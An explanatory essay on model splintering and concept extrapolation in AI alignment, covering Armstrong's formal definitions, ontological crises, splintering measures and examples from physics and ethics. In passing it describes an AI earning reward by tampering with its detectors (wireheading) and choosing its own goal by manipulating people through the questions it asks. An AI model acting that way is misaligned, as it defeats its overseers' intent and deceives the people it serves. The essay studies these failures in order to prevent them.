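# Model splintering and concept extrapolation: can meta-preferences choose how a broken concept is extended?

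## What happens to a goal when the concept it is stated in comes apart?

Model splintering happens when someone states a goal in terms of a concept that later turns out to cover several different things. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher who worked at the University of Oxford, named the problem in 2020. He was thinking mainly of artificial intelligence, where a machine pursues the goal a designer gave it in circumstances the designer never saw, but the same thing happens to people and to laws. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from the cases where someone learned it to new ones. When a goal depends on the concept, he calls this value extrapolation.

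*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay, came with it. Medical advances then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be out of bed the next day. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death, and they would have to revise that too if doctors learned to rebuild brains. On this account, nearly every concept outside mathematics is a label for a set of features that happen to occur together, and the label fits badly once those features stop occurring together.

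### A goal with two readings

A feature is a property that a model of the world uses to describe things, such as colour, temperature or "is happy". A reward function gives each outcome a number, and a machine with one looks for actions that lead to high numbers. Designers can rarely write a reward function in full. More often they supply training cases, which are examples with the right score, and let a learning system find a rule that reproduces the scores. The system is off-distribution when it meets situations unlike its training cases.

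Suppose a designer wants a machine to increase happiness and trains it on scenes from ordinary life. To keep the example simple, everyone in these scenes who feels good also endorses the life they are leading, and no one who feels bad does. Two rules then fit the training cases equally well. Candidate A scores an outcome by how pleasant it feels, while Candidate B scores it by how far the person endorses their life. Both are candidate extensions of the old concept, meaning versions of it that agree on the old cases and disagree on new ones.

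Now the machine gains a new ability. It can either put a person into a lasting and very pleasant dream or improve the person's ordinary life.

| Outcome | A: pleasant feeling | B: endorsed life |
|---|---|---|
| Training case: a week of illness | 2 | 2 |
| Training case: an evening with friends | 7 | 7 |
| Option X: a lasting pleasant dream | 10 | 0 |
| Option Y: an improved ordinary life | 6 | 7 |

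A machine that learned A will choose the dream, and a machine that learned B will choose the improved life, even though both got every training case right. More training on similar cases, such as evenings with friends, would not help, because those cases would also score the same on A and B.

Other candidates besides A and B also fit all the old cases, such as a mixture that puts weight *w* on A and the rest on B. The mixture scores option X at 10*w* and option Y at 7 − *w*, so X, the dream, scores higher when *w* exceeds 7/11, or about 0.64. Discussing a set of pictures in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong made the similar point that seeing only two possible readings in the data is a human judgement about which features matter.

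### Ontological crisis

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) called this problem an ontological crisis before Armstrong took it up. An ontology is the model an agent uses to describe its surroundings. De Blanc imagined an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, its new description of the world may contain no atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything.

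De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old model into the new one. The agent finds the mapping between the two models under which each best predicts the other's behaviour, then gives each new state the value of the old state it corresponds to. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places, wants to be at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five places. The program put all the value on the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he meant the paper to start work on the problem.

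De Blanc also remarked that people go through such crises, and suggested finding out how they cope. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild aims that made sense only within the old view. Model splintering is a broader term than ontological crisis. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that he sees a continuum, from asking whether a car in a new colour is still a car to a change of ontology.

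### Lost machines and undecided people

In many cases of splintering, the people involved know exactly what they meant, and only the machine gets the concept wrong. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which during training is always at the far right of the level. Franklin and colleagues recount that agents trained this way tend to run to the right even when experimenters move the coin elsewhere. The training rewards had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Franklin and colleagues also describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was useless for diagnosis, because it in fact detected chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung.

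At other times, people are also undecided about how to extend a concept. Armstrong's example on AXRP is temperature, which began as the difference between "it feels hot today" and "it feels cold today". One descendant of that idea is a quantity in physics that relates energy to entropy, and another is the study of how warmth feels to a person. The old usage doesn't determine which is the real successor. He contrasts this with energy, which had more or less a single continuation in physics after relativity. Human rights, he says, have extended fairly easily because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and the fiercest disputes concern embryos and foetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much harder to extend.

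When only the machine fails to apply the concept correctly, someone already knows the answer, and a designer can supply it by answering a question or adding a few pictures of collapsed lungs without drains. When people are undecided themselves, asking them produces either no answer or one they make up on the spot. Armstrong thinks people have partial values, formed in many real and imagined settings, that contradict one another when anyone tries to write them out or extend them. He does not think there is a complete set of human values for a machine to discover.

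The happiness example can be either kind of case, depending on the person. For someone who finds it obvious that a dream is no substitute for a life, the machine has made a mistake that one sentence can correct. Others will hesitate, and more will do so if the ordinary life on offer is painful. For them, A and B are both faithful extensions of what they used to mean by happiness, and no further fact about that earlier meaning will decide between options X and Y.

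### Notice, produce, choose

Armstrong's proposal has three steps. First, the machine must notice when features that always appeared together in training no longer do. In a toy case he described on the AXRP podcast, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it gains the ability to change the writing, so a frowning face can carry the word "happy". A system that doesn't notice this may keep producing such pictures and collecting its reward.

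Next the machine must produce the candidate rules, in this case one that relies on the face and another that relies on the writing. Ordinary machine learning produces a single rule, with no indication that others fit the data equally well. Armstrong considers this step one of the bigger challenges, perhaps harder than choosing between the candidates. He says that if a machine is deciding between making happy people and making videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved.

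That is fair for the videos, because everybody knows which of the two they want, but it is much less reassuring for A and B. If a machine finds both pleasant feeling and the endorsed life and reports them to an undecided person, that person still has the difficult task of choosing between them.

The last step is to choose among the candidates or blend them. Asking a human works for present systems, but Armstrong calls it a stopgap. One of his two more ambitious ideas is to consult meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, how much they should count or how to combine them. Someone who hesitates over the dream may still believe that illusions shouldn't satisfy their wishes, which would favour B. Someone else may want their values to be as simple as possible, which might favour A. The other idea is conservative blending, in which the machine acts on a cautious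 combination of all the candidates, so nobody has to say which is correct. Option Y does tolerably well on both scales, while option X fails completely on one, so a machine using a sufficiently cautious blend would pick Y.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of using meta-preferences is older than the term model splintering. Armstrong set it out in a 2019 research agenda that described how to combine one person's many partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function, a rule that ranks states of the world by number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining the results. Meta-preferences affect that procedure by raising or lowering the weight of ordinary preferences.

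The post on model splintering followed in 2020. It shifted the focus from the person to the model, and was about what happens to a goal when a machine moves from one imperfect description of the world to another. According to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, Armstrong's company of that name, which Rebecca Gorman co-founded, began work on value extrapolation in February 2022. A month later, in a public Q&A, Armstrong quoted the company's belief that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment", which means getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values.

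In the discussion under Armstrong's founding post, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), some readers asked what his approach added to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal from years earlier that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scheme idealises the person and derives the values from that idealised person, while his own extends features from one model to another and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology. Another reader asked whose way of extending values the company would use, given how much people differ. The reply was that the company aimed first for a method acceptable to one given human and would generalise from there.

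The AXRP podcast interview dates from September 2022, and the primer by Franklin and colleagues from 2023. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent that solves the coin problem without new reward information. By then the practical work was mostly about producing candidates, but the 2019 agenda was still relevant. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked what rules out a reading of human values on which they all reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that grows every day, reaches a certain length. Everything people have done so far fits such a reading. Armstrong appealed partly to simplicity and partly to meta-preferences. He said that people would tend to say no if asked whether they would like their values to flip for a reason like that.

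### What the choice would rest on

Hardly anybody would disagree about the blockchain. Armstrong uses history as evidence that people can also extend their values well in harder cases. The men who declared that all men are created equal did not intend to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from that declaration to women's suffrage. A commenter on the founding post objected that people have done this while surrounded by others much like themselves, with whom they benefited from cooperating, and that little is known about how they would do without that pressure. Armstrong replied that he did not put much weight on the historical record, except as something to investigate.

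The choice therefore depends a good deal on the meta-preferences, which people may not have in the cases that matter. A person who has never considered a lasting pleasant dream may have no view on what should count as happiness in one until someone asks. If people do have such views, a different wording or another month's thought might reverse them. Even a firmly held view may not be precise enough to pick a candidate. "My happiness should be real" seems to favour B, but the pleasure in the dream is real pleasure, and "real" is another word the person learned in ordinary life. Armstrong concedes the point in general terms. He told AXRP that whether a concept has extrapolated well is itself a judgement based on human values, which have to be extrapolated too.

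## How is splintering defined, and can it be detected?

Armstrong's 2020 definition compares an old model of the world, in which someone stated a goal, with a new one, in which a machine pursues it. Splintering occurs when there is more than one reasonable way to translate the goal into the new model and they disagree. Many other approaches start from an ideal model and measure how closely a real machine approximates it. Armstrong compares one imperfect model directly with the next, partly because nobody can write down the ideal one. He also thinks an ideal reasoner would not notice splintering. A theoretical agent that considers every possible program would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between programs. It does this after every observation, so nothing in its calculations would distinguish this change from any other.

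### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as a triple, *M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*). *F* is the set of features. *E* is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. *Q* is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some facts when others are known. In Newtonian physics, *F* includes mass and velocity, and *E* leaves out objects moving close to the speed of light, where the theory fails.

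In a small example from Armstrong's *Generalised models*, pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4, temperature is their product, and all sixteen combinations of pressure and volume are equally likely. Someone who learns that the temperature is 4 can infer that the pressure is 1, 2 or 4, each with probability one third. If they also learn that the volume is 2, the pressure must be 2.

A new model *M*′ = (*F*′, *E*′, *Q*′) is a refinement of *M* if it covers everything *M* covered and is at least as good by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. To compare the two, Armstrong uses a projection map *q* from environments in the new model to environments in the old one. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it. Some new environments may have no counterpart in the old model, so *q* doesn't have to apply to all of them.

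For instance, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation is more accurate and adds a feature, the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which varies from gas to gas. Here *q* simply forgets the extra feature, so a litre of oxygen and a litre of nitrogen at the same temperature and pressure map to the same old environment. To check that the new model is no worse, Armstrong translates its predictions back into the old terms:

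*Q*₀′(*A* | *B*) = *Q*′(*q*⁻¹(*A*) | *q*⁻¹(*B*))

*A* and *B* are sets of old environments, and *q*⁻¹(*A*) is the set of all new environments that map into *A*. If *Q*₀′ is at least as good as *Q*, the new model is a refinement.

### Bleggs and rubes

A refactoring rewrites a reward function in terms of the new model's features. If *R* is the old reward function, *R*′ is a refactoring of it when *R*′(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every new environment *e* to which *q* applies. *R*′ can take any value in environments where *q* does not apply.

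Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how much freedom this leaves. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that do not glow. A machine is trained only on typical bleggs and rubes and earns one point for each rube. It is then given a furred rube, which is typical except for its fur.

| Rule | Typical rube | Typical blegg | Furred rube |
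|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All five rules fit every training case, as does any other weighting of the four features that adds up to 1. The last rule takes a point away for being red, the opposite of what a designer who identifies rubes by colour would want. This does no harm as long as the features occur together. If the machine can make out only that a distant object is red, it can use *Q* to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and the score is still 1.

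New features don't cause splintering by themselves. A machine might notice that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, but if the colours still correlate with the other features, the rules still give matching classifications for everything the machine can expect to meet. A single furred rube causes splintering, even among a billion ordinary rubes and a trillion bleggs, because the rules give conflicting classifications for it.

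Taken strictly, though, this test would find splintering everywhere. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. The rule "count red objects, except this one" agrees with "count red objects" on all the old cases but not on the new one. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which approximately reproduce the old values and are simple to state in terms of the features. This restriction is meant to exclude grue-like concepts, which fit all past cases but change for no apparent reason, like the values that reverse at a certain blockchain length.

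A refinement splinters a reward function if it leaves no unique natural refactoring. There may be several natural refactorings, as with pleasant feeling and the endorsed life (candidates A and B in the happiness example), or none, as when de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent adopts a physics without atoms. Armstrong extends the definition to features by imagining a reward for having the feature; the feature splinters if that reward does. For example, "total rest mass" splinters when the model changes from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

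### Why the training model matters

A series of natural refactorings can produce a result that is not a natural refactoring of the original. Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every blue object is an egg, but outside training colour and shape vary independently. The machine begins with one feature, colour, and a reward for red objects.

The agent first moves into the wider world while still describing objects only by colour, and later learns to recognise shape. Neither step splinters its reward. At the first step, the natural refactoring is to count red objects, because colour is the only feature the agent can use. By the second, its reward function already covers red eggs and blue cubes and gives points only for the red eggs, so the natural refactoring is still to count red objects.

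Comparing the training model directly with the final model gives a different result. In training, the red objects and the cubes were the same objects, so "count red objects" and "count cubes" are equally good ways to extend the reward, and the reward has splintered. The two steps led the machine to count red objects without anyone having decided that it should. If it had learned about shape first and colour later, the same process would have led it to count cubes.

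Armstrong concludes that a machine should look for splintering by comparing each new model with its model of the training environment, rather than with the previous model. The machine therefore has to keep a record of its training for as long as it operates, in enough detail to re-examine it using features the machine did not have during training.

### Measuring how far a reward has split

Such a record allows a machine to detect a split in features that nobody noticed during training. For example, all the rubes in training might have contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium. When the machine later learns about the metals, it can check the training cases and find that metal and colour always matched. If it also finds many vanadium rubes outside training, it can conclude that its reward has more than one natural reading.

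Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* separates splintering into two stages, first of the rewarded feature and then of the reward itself. In its example, a machine interacts with people and earns a point whenever someone clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". It then learns to recognise smiles and finds that people who smile almost always click. The rewarded feature has splintered at this point, because the reward could be for smiling or for clicking, but the reward is still intact because whatever produces smiles also produces clicks. The reward splinters when the machine learns that some smiling people leave without clicking and some bored people click at random.

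The post also proposes a numerical measure. Each possible reward rule *r* gets a weight:

*f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*, *R*) − *c*(*r*))

Here *d* is the distance between the rule's scores and the training scores, and *c* is the rule's complexity. Rules that fit well and are simple get more weight. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest expected score a machine could achieve by pursuing *r* alone. The amount of splintering is then:

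Σ *f*(*r*)*m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*)*r*)

The first part adds up the most the machine could achieve on each rule if it served only that rule. The second is the most it could achieve on the weighted mixture of all the rules with a single course of action. The difference is never negative, and it is large when doing well on different rules requires incompatible actions.

In the happiness example, suppose A, pleasant feeling, and B, the endorsed life, each have weight 0.5, and the machine must choose between the lasting dream and the improved ordinary life. The best available score is 10 under A alone and 7 under B alone, so the first part is 8.5. On the mixture, the dream scores 5 and the improved life scores 6.5, so the second part is 6.5 and the difference is 2. Now suppose the machine cannot produce the dream and must choose between the improved life and an evening with friends. The evening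 scores 7 under both rules, the highest available score under either, so the difference is 0. A and B are still different rules, but they don't conflict over what the machine should do until it can create dreams.

Armstrong would set a threshold above which the machine becomes more cautious or asks people for more training examples. It should ask questions that distinguish between rules that fit the data well but that it can't satisfy together. But a capable machine might predict that one fair-sounding question would lead people to endorse A and another to endorse B, so it would choose its own goal by choosing the question. Armstrong suggests training the machine on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but the same difficulty applies to the idea of manipulation. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful machine would reach a point where people had nothing left to teach it.

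The measure also gives the same reading whether the machine has misunderstood people or the people themselves are undecided. Armstrong wants machines to tell these cases apart, which in his formalism means checking whether the new model also splinters the person's own reward function. That check requires a good model of the person.

### Sensors and constant features

Armstrong applies the definition to wireheading, in which a machine earns its reward by interfering with the signal meant to measure its success. A machine might have five features for what an object is really like and five more for what its detectors report. The two sets always match in training, so the reward could be for real rubes or for detector readings. Once the machine's model includes situations where they differ, such as a tampered detector, the reward has splintered, and the machine can ask which was intended.

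Features that never vary in training are a harder case. If a machine learns to tell happy people from sad people using only human examples, its training may give it no basis for ranking a happy human above a cheerful-looking robot. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to add a term such as *α* log *Q*(*e*) to the reward, which penalises situations that were improbable in the training model. The reward would fall by about 2.3*α* for a situation with a probability of one in ten, and by about 6.9*α* for one with a probability of one in a thousand.

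Armstrong thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive as it stands. If time is a feature, everything that happens after training is unfamiliar. Designers could list the features that are free to change, or include robots in the training set as negative examples, but either way they would have to foresee the relevant difference.

### Detection in current systems

All these methods assume that the machine has features that reveal the split. Ordinary classifiers often lack them, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A classifier can tell cats from vehicles without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and this one's internal features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard detection method, which measures how far an image's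 features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues also tested larger models by training a separate detector on their features, with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the unfamiliar examples, which no real monitor would have, the detector could not fully separate the two kinds of image on difficult datasets. A better measure of distance between features would not solve that problem. The experiments concerned new kinds of object, whereas splintering concerns new readings of an old label, but the same weakness applies. A machine with no feature for whether people endorse their lives cannot produce candidate B, so it will find no conflict between A and B.

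A monitor that reacts to novelty will also raise many false alarms, because most new situations are harmless. The monitor in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement instead. It generates many variants of a classifier's predictions, all consistent with what the classifier learned in training, and records how far the most divergent variant differs from the main classifier on familiar data. After deployment, it repeats the calculation on incoming data and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with the disagreement on familiar data.

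Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitor on data that included heart disease records, tissue slides from different hospitals and predictions of whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. It gave few false alarms when a change in the data did not affect accuracy, and was competitive with existing methods at catching changes that did.

This is fairly close to what Armstrong wanted, since it compares several rules that fit the training data and measures their disagreement against a baseline fixed during training. However, the variants differ only in the last layer of the network, so they can't disagree about a distinction that their shared features leave out. The monitor is also meant to detect falling accuracy, which assumes there is a correct answer, and there may not be one for someone undecided between A and B.

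### How much depends on "simple" and "approximately"

Armstrong acknowledges that his definition relies on loose terms. Anyone applying it has to choose how approximate a refactoring may be. A and B differ by 1 point on the improved ordinary life and by 10 on the dream, so someone who ignores differences of up to 2 points will find splintering only for the dream. He suggests replacing the yes-or-no definition with degrees of naturalness and degrees of splintering.

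Simplicity is more troublesome, because it depends on which features are taken as basic. In Armstrong's example, a new feature could record either the temperature or how far it is from the usual one, and he notes that the choice matters a great deal. His *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares a person's mental features to a language. A cook has separate concepts for a boning knife and a filleting knife, while other people have only "kitchen knife". A situation seems complex when describing it takes rare features or many caveats. On this account, model splintering happens when someone has seen enough unusual things to make changing the language worthwhile. But the standard of simplicity then changes along with the model, just when the machine has to use it to choose among refactorings.

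The choice of language can affect whether the machine detects a problem. Suppose its language has a single feature for pleasant feeling but must build "endorses their life" out of many smaller features, which adds 3 to the complexity of B. The weight of B falls from 0.5 to about 0.025, and the measured splintering between the dream and the improved life falls from 2 to about 0.17. A threshold of 1 would detect the split in the first language but not in the second, although the actions that A and B each recommend have not changed.

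Requiring simplicity can also exclude the right answer. One reader of the 2020 post imagined a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine ought to sort every rube except that one, which looks like the kind of arbitrary exception the definition rejects. The exception becomes natural only if the machine has a feature for whether an object is on display.

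Whether a reward splinters also depends on how the map *q* is defined. In the example of colour and shape, if *q* ignores the shape of every object in the wider world, a red egg maps to a red object and must score 1, so the reward does not splinter. The ambiguity appears only if *q* applies to objects like those in training and leaves out red eggs. Anyone using the definition must therefore first decide which new situations count as the same as old ones.

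### New inputs or new features?

A commenter on the 2020 post objected that Armstrong had merged two different problems, going off-distribution and splintering. For example, a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs could learn to tell them apart by colour. A white cat would then be off-distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities would be the same as before. The commenter described this as something that happens to a machine, whereas a machine causes splintering itself by changing its model.

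Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one problem might apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. A designer might handle new inputs by controlling the machine's surroundings or warning it when they change, and might handle new features by restricting how the machine revises its model. The commenter agreed that once something had gone wrong, the options might be much the same, such as switching the machine off. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what a machine could do for itself at that point, and that detecting the problem was "a matter of degree".

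The formalism can represent both problems. It allows a refinement in which *E* grows and *F* stays the same, such as Armstrong's example of moving from a training environment to a larger test environment. The white cat is a case of this, and the reward splinters if a rule about colour and a rule about body shape are both natural. That fits the continuum he later described to AXRP. But the objection still matters in practice, because the features of many machine-learning systems never change after training, and a monitor that relied on such changes would never raise an alarm for those systems.

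The same commenter proposed preventing splintering by defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts, which every later model would retain. This keeps the definition of the reward stable, but people usually care about what the sensors measure. If a machine is rewarded for low readings on carbon dioxide detectors, the meaning of "reading" may never splinter, but the machine can still earn the reward by tampering with the detectors.

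### Generalised models

Armstrong later restated the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations, or morphisms, between them. The objects here are what he calls generalised models, and the morphisms link possible worlds in one model with compatible worlds in another. In the strict version, the probabilities must match along these links, as if the two models were partial views of a single reality.

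Newtonian mechanics and relativity don't match in this way, because they make different predictions at high speeds. For such cases, *Generalised models* introduces a "length", *L*, which is the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make them fit. If one model gives a probability of 0.5 that a room is empty and another gives 0.7, *L* is 0.4, because the probabilities of "empty" and "occupied" each differ by 0.2. *L* measures how far two descriptions of the world conflict, but it doesn't include a reward function, so it cannot show by itself whether a goal has splintered.

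A category theorist examined this version in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) and concluded that Armstrong had not yet settled which transformations should count as morphisms. One problem is that a link between two worlds either exists or doesn't, while the models use probabilities. The theorist suggests replacing these links with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. With a suitable definition, mathematicians might be able to prove that a given procedure for updating a model is safe, or that it must fail under certain conditions.

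Armstrong listed similar shortcomings in the slides *“Generalised” models*. The formalism handles changes of environment well, but it does not integrate features or improvements to *Q* properly, which makes transitions between models hard to understand. He told AXRP that he had built it so that any change of ontology could be expressed in one framework, and that he did not know whether it was useful "except as a thinking tool". It is so general that he could easily construct toy examples in which concept extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He thought the difficulty of extending actual human values was much more a question for experiments than for theory.

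## Can the facts settle the successor without any meta-preference?

If the facts determined the right successor to a splintered concept, nobody would need to consult meta-preferences, because a machine could find the successor by learning more science. Physics is the best place to look for such successors, but even there the record is mixed.

### Energy, temperature and warmth

Energy is Armstrong's example of a concept with one clear successor, though the successor differs from the original. Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, point out that energy and momentum stop being independent in special relativity and become parts of a single quantity, energy-momentum. In general relativity, physicists and philosophers still disagree about how to define the energy of gravity itself. Armstrong told AXRP that energy in general relativity may be an exception to the usual pattern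 in physics, where concepts extend cleanly. He also acknowledged that the pattern may be partly an illusion, since physicists may have discarded other possible successors.

The concept of temperature has two successors, the physical quantity and felt warmth, which are easy to tell apart. A metal bench and a wooden bench left outside overnight have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from the skin faster. An engineer needs the physical quantity, while someone choosing a bench for a cold park needs felt warmth. Knowing everything about both would still not settle which one an instruction like "keep the benches warm" refers to.

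*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) argues that whether a word keeps its meaning when theories change depends on how many other things it could have meant. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag must hold ten coins, because the number of coins has to be whole. Norton thinks "temperature" survived the move from thermodynamics to statistical physics in the same way. The older theory gives a body at a fixed temperature a fixed energy, while the newer one lets the energy fluctuate slightly, but the word could not have meant any other nearby physical quantity. Where the alternatives are close together, even a slight change of theory can move a word from one meaning to another.

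Norton was comparing two physical theories, so felt warmth was not among the alternatives, but including it gives "temperature" a close alternative. Norton also says there is no simple recipe for telling whether the alternatives are sparse or dense. People who think scientific theories describe an independent reality tend to find the alternatives sparse, while people who doubt this tend to find them dense.

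### What did Newton's "mass" refer to?

Mass is a harder case than energy because two quantities in relativity resemble Newtonian mass. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same however fast an object moves. Relativistic mass is the object's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, so it grows with speed. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For the Moon, which moves around the Earth at about a kilometre per second, the two differ by about six parts in a trillion, too little for Newton to have noticed.

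| Newtonian belief | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Mass does not depend on speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | false | true |

The last row may be the most surprising. If two objects with rest masses of 1 kilogram fly apart, each at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the pair has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms.

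Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field argued that Newtonians who said "mass" partially referred to both quantities and determinately referred to neither. If so, there is no fact about whether they were right that mass doesn't depend on speed, because one of the quantities depends on speed and the other doesn't.

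Others think "mass" did have a single referent. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes Newton to have meant rest mass, so that physicists later discovered he was wrong to think masses add up. It also notes that most physicists now reject the notion of relativistic mass. Strassler, a physicist, says that notion is appealing because it makes Einstein's theory look at first like a simple update of Newton's. These are good reasons to prefer rest mass today, but they concern which concept is more useful to physicists, and Field asked what Newtonians had been referring to. Norton answers that Newtonian and relativistic physics assign the Moon the same mass, which is enough for both to refer to the same property. But rest mass and relativistic mass both match Newton's figure for the Moon, so the match doesn't show which one Newtonians were referring to.

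Duerr and Pitts treat rest-energy, the energy of a system in the frame where its momentum is zero, as mass's successor in a more modest sense, because it keeps some of mass's old roles. It does not keep all of them; for instance, only energy-momentum is guaranteed to be conserved. Calling something a successor in this sense involves deciding which of the old roles matter most.

This isn't a problem for physicists, because they can define both quantities and calculate with whichever is convenient. But it matters for a machine whose goal is to reduce the mass of a moving object. Slowing the object down would reduce its mass on one reading but not on the other.

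### Honour, gender and equality

Moral concepts tend to have many close neighbours, so Norton's account gives little reason to expect their meanings to remain stable. Armstrong's main example is honour. People have used the word for reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a right to go first, a code of conduct and the taking of revenge, though someone in an honour culture would probably have felt that it was one definite thing. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek machine to increase people's honour. In a modern city, that machine could promote integrity or encourage blood feuds, and historians could trace either policy back to the original concept.

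He then imagines Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, telling a machine to protect women. In middle-class England before 1870, someone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could infer that she could not vote, could not own property if married, and was expected to run a household and guard her virginity. Those features no longer go together. "Protect women" could now mean defending women's legal rights or enforcing the restrictions that many Victorians regarded as protection. Here the facts about past usage favour the second reading, which most people today would reject. Armstrong warns against simply telling Babbage to use modern concepts instead, because those will splinter too.

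His example of a concept that people extended well is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Yet he also told AXRP that people's feelings about fairness point in many directions. Someone can make almost any behaviour look fair by telling a story in the right way. He regards equality before the law as a successful distillation of those feelings, but if people discarded the concept and rebuilt it from the same feelings, they might end up with something quite different. The extension to women's suffrage is easier to see in hindsight than it would have been in 1776.

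Facts helped to settle the dispute over women's suffrage. Opponents often claimed that women were unfit for political judgement, and evidence could show that this was false. But someone could accept the evidence and still say that each household should have one vote, cast by the husband. A reformer needs a view about how principles should be extended to answer this objection, such as that a right should not depend on a trait irrelevant to its purpose. Such a view is a meta-preference, or something very close to one.

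In his slides on generalised models, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. One person could hold all these loyalties while Yugoslavia existed under communist rule. When the country broke up, such people had to choose between them. Even if they had known everything about the break-up, they could not have worked out from that which loyalties to keep.

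### Grue

A sensible person might defend any of the candidates so far, but in the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a kind that nobody would. Given some future date, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ only for emeralds first examined after the date, which should be green under the first description and blue under the second.

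More emeralds don't help. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that the next emerald examined before the date will look green, so seeing one leaves the odds between them unchanged:

*P*(all green | evidence) / *P*(all grue | evidence) = *P*(all green) / *P*(all grue)

If people think "all green" is a million times more likely after seeing the evidence, they must have thought so before seeing it. The same holds for values. "An endorsed life is good until 2100 and bad afterwards" fits everything anyone has ever wanted, and so does Filan's blockchain example.

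Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on the starting vocabulary. The definition of "grue" mentions a date if we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before then and bleen otherwise.

Armstrong told AXRP that a machine should ignore such reversals unless something points to them, as scientists do. Someone who really wanted their bank balance to fall after a certain date would probably have left some trace of this, such as a plan to withdraw the money. This rule is reasonable for the blockchain case, but Filan also raised a harder one, in which someone switches off everyone's consciousness. Consciousness has never varied in this way either, but nearly everyone would say that losing it changes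 the value of everything else. Armstrong replied that human judgement clearly distinguishes the two cases. A rule that values cheerful behaviour is shorter than one that values it only in conscious beings, so a machine that avoided every extra condition would leave out consciousness along with the conditions that don't matter.

### Videos of happy people

Simplicity can also pick the wrong candidate when no strange predicates are involved. Armstrong describes a machine trained on high-scoring videos of happy people and low-scoring videos of sad people. Its designer wants people to be happy, but the rule that best fits the training data is "make videos like these", because the scores were given to the videos themselves. The videos reflect the people's happiness only indirectly, and some of the people may have been acting.

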